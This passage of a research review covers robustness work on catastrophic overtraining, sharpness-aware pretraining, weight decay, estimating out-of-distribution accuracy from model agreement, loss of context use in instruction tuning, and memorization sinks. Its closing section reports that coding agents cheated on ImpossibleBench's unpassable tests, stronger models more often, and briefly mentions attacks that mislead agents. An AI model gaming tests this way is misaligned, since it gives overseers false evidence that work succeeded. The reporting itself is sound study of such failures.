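2dγ²s − s² = (2dγ² − s)s.

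Suppose the four features have strengths 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.3, and the noise variance is 0.125. Then 2dγ² = 1, and learning a feature of strength s changes the loss after noise by (1 − s)s.

| Features learned | Loss before noise | Damage from noise | Loss after noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.73 | 1.00 | 21.73 | – |
| 4 | 4.73 | 5.00 | 9.73 | −12.00 |
| 4, 2 | 0.73 | 7.00 | 7.73 | −2.00 |
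| 4, 2, 0.8 | 0.09 | 7.80 | 7.89 | +0.16 |
| 4, 2, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.00 | 8.10 | 8.10 | +0.21 |

The base model improves with every feature it learns, but pretraining past the second feature makes the noisy model worse. If the noise variance were below 0.0375, learning even the weakest feature would improve the noisy model, so longer pretraining would never hurt.

The theory assumes that the fine-tuning task uses the same features as the pretraining task, but at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature to its new strength and leaves unlearned features at zero. Suppose the feature with strength 0.8 in the pretraining task has strength 4 in the fine-tuning task. If pretraining stopped before the model learned this feature, it stays at zero and adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the loss on the pretraining task. If the model did learn it, fine-tuning raises it to 4, and it adds (4 − 0.8)² = 10.24.

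Theorem 4.7 generalizes this example. If the new task requires much greater strengths for all features beyond some point, then learning those features in pretraining increases the pretraining loss measured after fine-tuning. Regularization (here, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained network) can delay this effect, but it also makes the network worse at the new task.

With a penalty weight of 4, fine-tuning would move the feature in the example only to (4 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 1.44. The feature would add 0.41 to the pretraining loss, less than the 0.64 from leaving it unlearned, so longer pretraining would still lower the pretraining loss after fine-tuning. However, the feature would be 2.56 below the strength needed for the new task, which would add 6.55 to that task's loss.

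The theorem explains only the loss of pretrained abilities. Without the penalty, longer pretraining always helps with the new task in this linear model, because fine-tuning cannot learn a feature that pretraining left at zero. The theory therefore does not explain why OLMo-1B became worse at following instructions, the task it was fine-tuned for.

### Evidence from other groups

Other researchers have found related but mostly weaker effects. *EvoLM* (2025) reports on models with a billion parameters, pretrained on 20 to 320 billion tokens and then fine-tuned for particular domains. The benefit of more pretraining levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and performance on some tasks could decline beyond that. This is partial evidence of catastrophic overtraining, at a much lower ratio of tokens to parameters than in OLMo-1B.

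Liew and Kato (2025) studied continued pretraining of existing models in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*. The longer the first stage of pretraining had lasted, the less a model gained from each increase in second-stage data. Its gains shrank, whereas catastrophic overtraining makes performance decline. In a 2024 translation study that Springer and colleagues cite, Isik and colleagues saw no decline in fine-tuned performance from longer pretraining.

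### Sharpness and the learning rate

Raghunathan's group returned to the problem in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), pretraining models with 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens. With standard training, longer pretraining again made the models more sensitive to fine-tuning. It also made them lose more performance from quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run.

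The team links this sensitivity to sharpness, or how steeply the pretraining loss curves upward as the weights move away from their pretrained values. For small changes to the weights, the loss rises by roughly half the squared distance moved times the curvature in the direction of the change. The curvature along the direction of fine-tuning increased with pretraining length.

Sharpness may be only part of the explanation. In the 2025 study, large changes to the weights raised the loss substantially more than the curvature predicted. Watts and colleagues found that such predictions were usually too high. The two studies used different models and fine-tuning tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but curvature alone does not reliably predict how much the loss will rise.

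The team tested three ways to reduce sharpness, including an existing training method called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM temporarily moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the update there, and applies it to the original weights. It resembles adversarial training, but changes the model's weights instead of its inputs. When two models with 60 million parameters were fine-tuned on code until they had learned it equally well, the pretraining loss rose by 0.1 after training with SAM and by 0.5 after standard training.

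Raising the peak learning rate in pretraining also helped, and so did shortening the annealing period. Annealing over the last 20% of training produced the best base model, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period tried, gave the best balance between learning new material and keeping old abilities.

This result makes the problem with the public checkpoints more serious, because OLMo-1B's falling learning rate may have caused some of its decline. The controlled runs from 2025 all ended with a learning rate of zero, which reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also examines the role of learning rates, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes omitting the decay.

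SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each training step, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only near the end of pretraining. They took an OLMo-2-1B model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, either with SAM or with the standard method. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model was slightly worse, averaging 42.9 on a set of benchmarks compared with 43.2 for the standard model. But it lost 31% less benchmark performance than the standard model after fine-tuning on MetaMath, 22% less on StackMathQA and 35% less on Tülu-3. It also lost 40% less performance when quantized to 4 bits.

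The result for a fourth dataset, MusicPile, is unclear because the paper reports an improvement in one section and no improvement in its conclusion. The experiment shows that a different final stage can reduce forgetting in a model of this size. It does not show that 4 trillion tokens was too many, because it did not vary the length of the original pretraining.

### Weight decay

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that the best base model is not always the best one to fine-tune. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, and developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. The team pretrained models with different strengths and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including six that require step-by-step reasoning. The table shows which of the tested strengths gave the best pretraining loss and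 which gave the best results after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best value before fine-tuning | Best value after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Pretraining loss and performance after fine-tuning conflicted most clearly in the OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706. Yet both models with higher weight decay did better after fine-tuning than the model with 0.1. This advantage persisted when the team varied the learning rate in pretraining, and the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning.

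The reason for this advantage is less certain. Linear probes classified the topic and sentiment of texts more accurately when they used frozen features from models trained with higher weight decay. These models also overfitted their training data less. Han and colleagues describe these explanations as correlational, because they could not change one property while holding the others fixed.

The study varied weight decay, and its two OLMo-2 groups differed in learning-rate schedule as well as training length, so it is not a replication of the 2025 work. It also mainly measured how well models learned new tasks, whereas Watts and colleagues measured how much models forgot. Models that learned the new tasks better sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities. The longest runs used only 140 tokens per parameter, and Han and colleagues caution that lower pretraining loss may matter more for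 very large models or much longer training.

### Options during fine-tuning

Using SAM, changing the learning-rate schedule or raising weight decay requires control over pretraining, which most people who fine-tune models do not have. Springer and colleagues suggest LP-FT, mixing old data into fine-tuning, or averaging weights as in WiSE-FT, but did not test these against catastrophic overtraining. Watts and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. It gave better results on models pretrained with SAM than on models with standard pretraining, so protection during fine-tuning did not make up for the difference in pretraining. Graphcore Research raises the open question of whether careful fine-tuning after long pretraining can give a better result than stopping pretraining earlier.

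## Predicting and detecting failures in deployment

The studies of fine-tuning and pretraining length measured accuracy on test sets with known answers. Developers rarely have such answers for the setting where people will use a model. For example, a hospital can cheaply collect thousands of new scans, but experts must label them before anyone can measure a model's accuracy on them. Raghunathan and her collaborators have therefore looked for ways to estimate OOD accuracy from unlabelled data.

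### Accuracy on the Line

The method builds on a regularity that Raghunathan helped to document at Stanford. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the ID and OOD accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models. On many datasets, a model's ID accuracy almost determined its OOD accuracy. The relation was closest to a straight line after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If Φ⁻¹ stands for this transform, the relation is

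Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b,

where the slope a and the intercept b depend on the pair of datasets.

The fit was often nearly perfect. R², which equals 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, was 0.995 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the replica CIFAR-10.1, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Neural networks and much simpler methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fell on the same line. Training for longer or on more ID data moved a model along the line.

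Miller and colleagues proved that such a line appears in a simple case with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. The shift moves the centres of the clouds in a random direction and changes their spread. Linear classifiers then fall close to a line, and closer to it as the number of input dimensions grows. The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the model. An adversary who knows the model can choose a direction that breaks the pattern, so the pattern is not guaranteed to hold under the worst-case changes that adversarial training addresses.

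Some natural shifts also break the linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in images of breast tissue from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. Fine-tuning methods can also move models off the line. In the 2022 study, LP-FT and plain fine-tuning gave different OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher ID accuracy do worse on OOD data.

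### Using agreement in place of labels

Fitting the accuracy line requires labelled OOD data, which is exactly what the developer lacks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that a second line, which needs no OOD labels, usually has almost the same slope and intercept. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the accuracy of several neural networks on labelled ID data.
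2. For each pair of networks, measure how often the two give the same answer on ID data, and how often they do so on unlabelled OOD data.
3. Apply the probit transform to these agreement rates and fit a line through them.
4. If the points lie close to the line, apply its slope and intercept to each network's ID accuracy.

In an invented example, one pair of networks agrees on 80% of ID inputs and 64% of OOD inputs, and another agrees on 92% and 80.6%. After the transform, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.4. A network with 90% ID accuracy has a transformed accuracy of 1.28. The line gives a transformed OOD accuracy of 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.4 = 0.75, or an OOD accuracy of about 77%.

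This simple version is called ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on OOD data. Suppose two networks in the example both have 90% ID accuracy and agree on 92% of ID inputs. The line predicts that they will agree on 80.6% of OOD inputs, but they agree on only 75%. ALine-D treats the extra disagreement as a sign of extra errors, so for this pair alone it would lower the estimate of OOD accuracy from 77% to about 71%. In practice, it combines the equations for all pairs and needs at least three networks.

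Baek and colleagues tested the method on replicas of standard image datasets, artificially corrupted images and shifts from practical applications. The table compares the average error of the predicted OOD accuracy, in percentage points, with the lowest error among four earlier methods. The best earlier method differs from row to row, and a developer without OOD labels would not know which one to choose.

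| OOD data | ALine-D | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another replica | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered colour saturation | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| FMoW satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 5.47 | 6.79 |
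| iWildCam wildlife photographs | 4.95 | 4.46 |

The method fails on the shifts in the last two rows. Agreement also did not follow a line on these shifts, with an R² of 0.23 on Camelyon17 and 0.42 on iWildCam. A developer could see this without labels and distrust the estimate, which is the method's main advantage over earlier ones. But Camelyon17 is also the closest match to Raghunathan's example of a model moving to a second hospital, and there the developer could tell that the estimate is unreliable but would still need labelled data to get a reliable one.

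The check is also imperfect. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement followed a line almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, yet the error was nearly 4 points. The slope was 0.84 for agreement and 0.77 for accuracy, a difference that can't be detected without labels. No theory yet explains why the slopes usually match for neural networks, or why they don't for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

A developer can use checkpoints from a single training run instead of a large collection of networks. When Baek and colleagues did this, the average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

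### Fine-tuned foundation models

Developers usually fine-tune large pretrained models only lightly, so fine-tuned copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The copies then agree too often on OOD data, and the method overestimates their accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), a follow-up from Carnegie Mellon and the Bosch Center for AI, compared three ways of making the copies differ: starting each with a different random head, shuffling the training data, and training each on a different tenth of the data.

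Only random heads worked reliably. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average prediction error was 14.6% of the true accuracy with random heads, 37.0% with shuffled data and 35.9% with different subsets. For a model that is 70% accurate, an error of 14.6% is about 10 points. On questions about Reddit posts, the errors were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9% respectively. Random heads also start feature distortion in full fine-tuning, so using them to predict OOD accuracy may also lower it.

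Mixing language models from different families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also produced matching lines. Among shifts that passed the agreement check, ALine-D's relative error ranged from 0.6% on a text-classification task to 17.8% on images of artworks. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and the study did not cover long written answers, a common use of language models.

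Even a precise accuracy estimate is an average over many inputs, so it does not show which patients a model will misdiagnose or whether its errors are dangerous. Those questions matter for safety, and answering them still requires labels or other evidence.

### Language models that stop following the prompt

A language model can also fail by ignoring information the user has supplied. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in pretraining. As they expected, instruction tuning at first made models follow the prompt more, but this effect then partly reversed while scores on standard benchmarks kept rising.

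The team fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and tested them repeatedly during training. One test used altered biographies of 500 real people. Another had 400 questions about passages describing fictional world events. In a third, the models were told to give famous quotations altered endings, such as a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy". The team scored the models by the share of answers that followed the prompt.

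For Llama2-7B trained on the TULU dataset, this share rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On the fictional events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining gradually. The decline often began well before the first pass through the training data ended, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. Explicitly telling the model to prefer the prompt did not prevent the decline.

Goyal and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. The drop remained when they deleted training examples that mentioned the countries or capitals used in a test, and also when they kept only examples that came with a passage of context. The drop almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of those examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the passage.

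Their explanation depends on the difference between two kinds of training example. In the first, the model has to read the passage to answer the question, for example to find out which instrument someone named Emmy loved playing. In the second, the passage is about someone like Einstein, and the model may already know the answer. Early in training, the model makes large errors on the first kind, and correcting them teaches it to use the passage. Once those errors are small, the second kind has more influence, and the model can improve on it by relying on memory. The team proved that this reversal occurs over the first two training steps of a one-layer model with a single attention head. In large models, the evidence comes from the filtering experiments.

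Two remedies had limited success. Adding examples with false facts, equal to 10% of the Alpaca dataset, helped on the altered biographies but not on the quotations. It also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, from 76% to 62%. Updating only the weights that control where the model directs attention helped on the fictional events but not on the other two tests.

### Tracking context use as a warning sign

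Schmidt Sciences' 2025 profile of Raghunathan, *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?*, suggests that developers could apply this result by tracking how often a model follows the user's information when it conflicts with the model's own knowledge. A steady decline would be an early warning that the model is becoming less adaptable, even as its benchmark scores rise. The profile also raises this concern about medicine and law, where a model might apply an outdated rule. Goyal and colleagues measured answers to artificial conflicts, so the link to failures in those fields is an inference.

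The later paper *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) makes such a signal harder to interpret. It compared three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning. When a prompt stated a false fact in one short sentence, the models followed it much less often after tuning.

| Model | Short false claim, before tuning | After tuning | False claim in a detailed passage, before tuning | After tuning |
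|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues consider the drop for short claims a sensible response to an unsupported falsehood. The tuned models still accepted most false claims with plausible detail, so this scepticism would offer little protection against a well-written deception. The study compared only the start and end of tuning, so it cannot confirm or refute the rise and fall during training. The direction of the change also varies between models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that instruction tuning usually made models follow contradictory context less or about as much, but made Qwen3-8B follow it more.

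Making a model rely more on context can also cause errors. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 models with more context improved their accuracy on health, law, economics and psychology when the test prompt contained supporting information, but generally reduced it when that information was missing or wrong. A useful warning sign would therefore need separate tests for correct new information and for false claims, because a single score for following the prompt does not distinguish between accepting one and accepting the other.

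### Memorization Sinks

Models can also reproduce private or copyrighted text that appeared repeatedly in their training data. Developers want to delete such text after training without harming the model's other abilities. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) argue that ordinary training makes this difficult and propose a way to prepare for deletion.

Raghunathan's team trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories that it saw once and 100 that it saw 128 times. They then tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated stories. One of their two methods worked well when the repeated text was random characters, but neither worked well on natural stories. Natural text shares grammar and vocabulary with everything else the model has learned, so the model can store a repeated story in the same neurons it uses for other text. The team proved that,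 in a simplified linear network, training favours this overlap.

The proposed method divides the neurons in part of each layer into shared neurons, which are active for every text, and "sinks", which are active only for some texts. In the small experiments, 70% of these neurons were shared, and each text activated a fixed selection of about 30% of the sinks. Training repeatedly reinforces patterns common to many texts in the shared neurons. Details specific to one text tend to fade from the shared neurons as other texts overwrite them, but they persist in that text's sinks, which other texts update less often. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

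The largest tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. The models still predicted unseen stories about as well as models with standard training, so they kept the benefit of repetition while losing much of the memorized text.

These runs were very short. The larger model was trained on just over one token per parameter, far fewer than the models in the overtraining study. The method also has to recognise repeated copies of a text. It still worked when 10% of these identifications were wrong, but much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could still extract the text, so the results do not yet show that the method protects privacy.

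### Whether repairs after training are enough

In the Schmidt Sciences profile, Raghunathan says that models exploit shortcuts and that "we do not have a very good way of actually updating these models". Raghunathan (2026) goes further in the abstract of *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale*, an April 2026 talk at Princeton, claiming that repairs after training fail because standard training entangles everything a model learns in the same neurons. She presents Memorization Sinks as the alternative and says one application of it produced the first "natively unlearnable" language models, which are built so that developers can later remove information from them.

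Ghosal and colleagues showed only that two removal methods damaged small models when used to remove natural text. They succeeded in removing random text in the same experiments, so the entanglement is not equally strong for everything a model learns. The difficulty of deleting memorized text also does not show that other failures are equally hard to repair.

Several fixes that leave pretraining unchanged work at least in part, including LP-FT and WiSE-FT for OOD accuracy. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests that models learn to give too little weight to the user's text because few training examples depend on it. Marking the examples that do with a special token during fine-tuning improved performance on tasks that require context. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, likewise found that models trained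 on examples with context made better use of the information they were given.

The comparison of SAM with standard pretraining showed that pretraining still limits what such repairs can achieve. These results give developers reason to change pretraining where they can, especially if deletion may later be necessary, but they do not justify abandoning later repairs.

### Agents

In her Princeton abstract, Raghunathan names agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, as a remaining challenge. In a 2025 paper listed on her ML Anthology page, her group studied how attackers can mislead agents that handle both images and text. Agreement-on-the-Line does not transfer directly to agents because it compares single answers on a fixed set of inputs, whereas an agent's early actions change what it encounters later.

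Coding agents also take the kinds of shortcuts that Raghunathan describes. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this with coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so every pass is evidence of cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. A higher pass rate on ordinary coding tests may therefore partly reflect greater skill at exploiting the tests.
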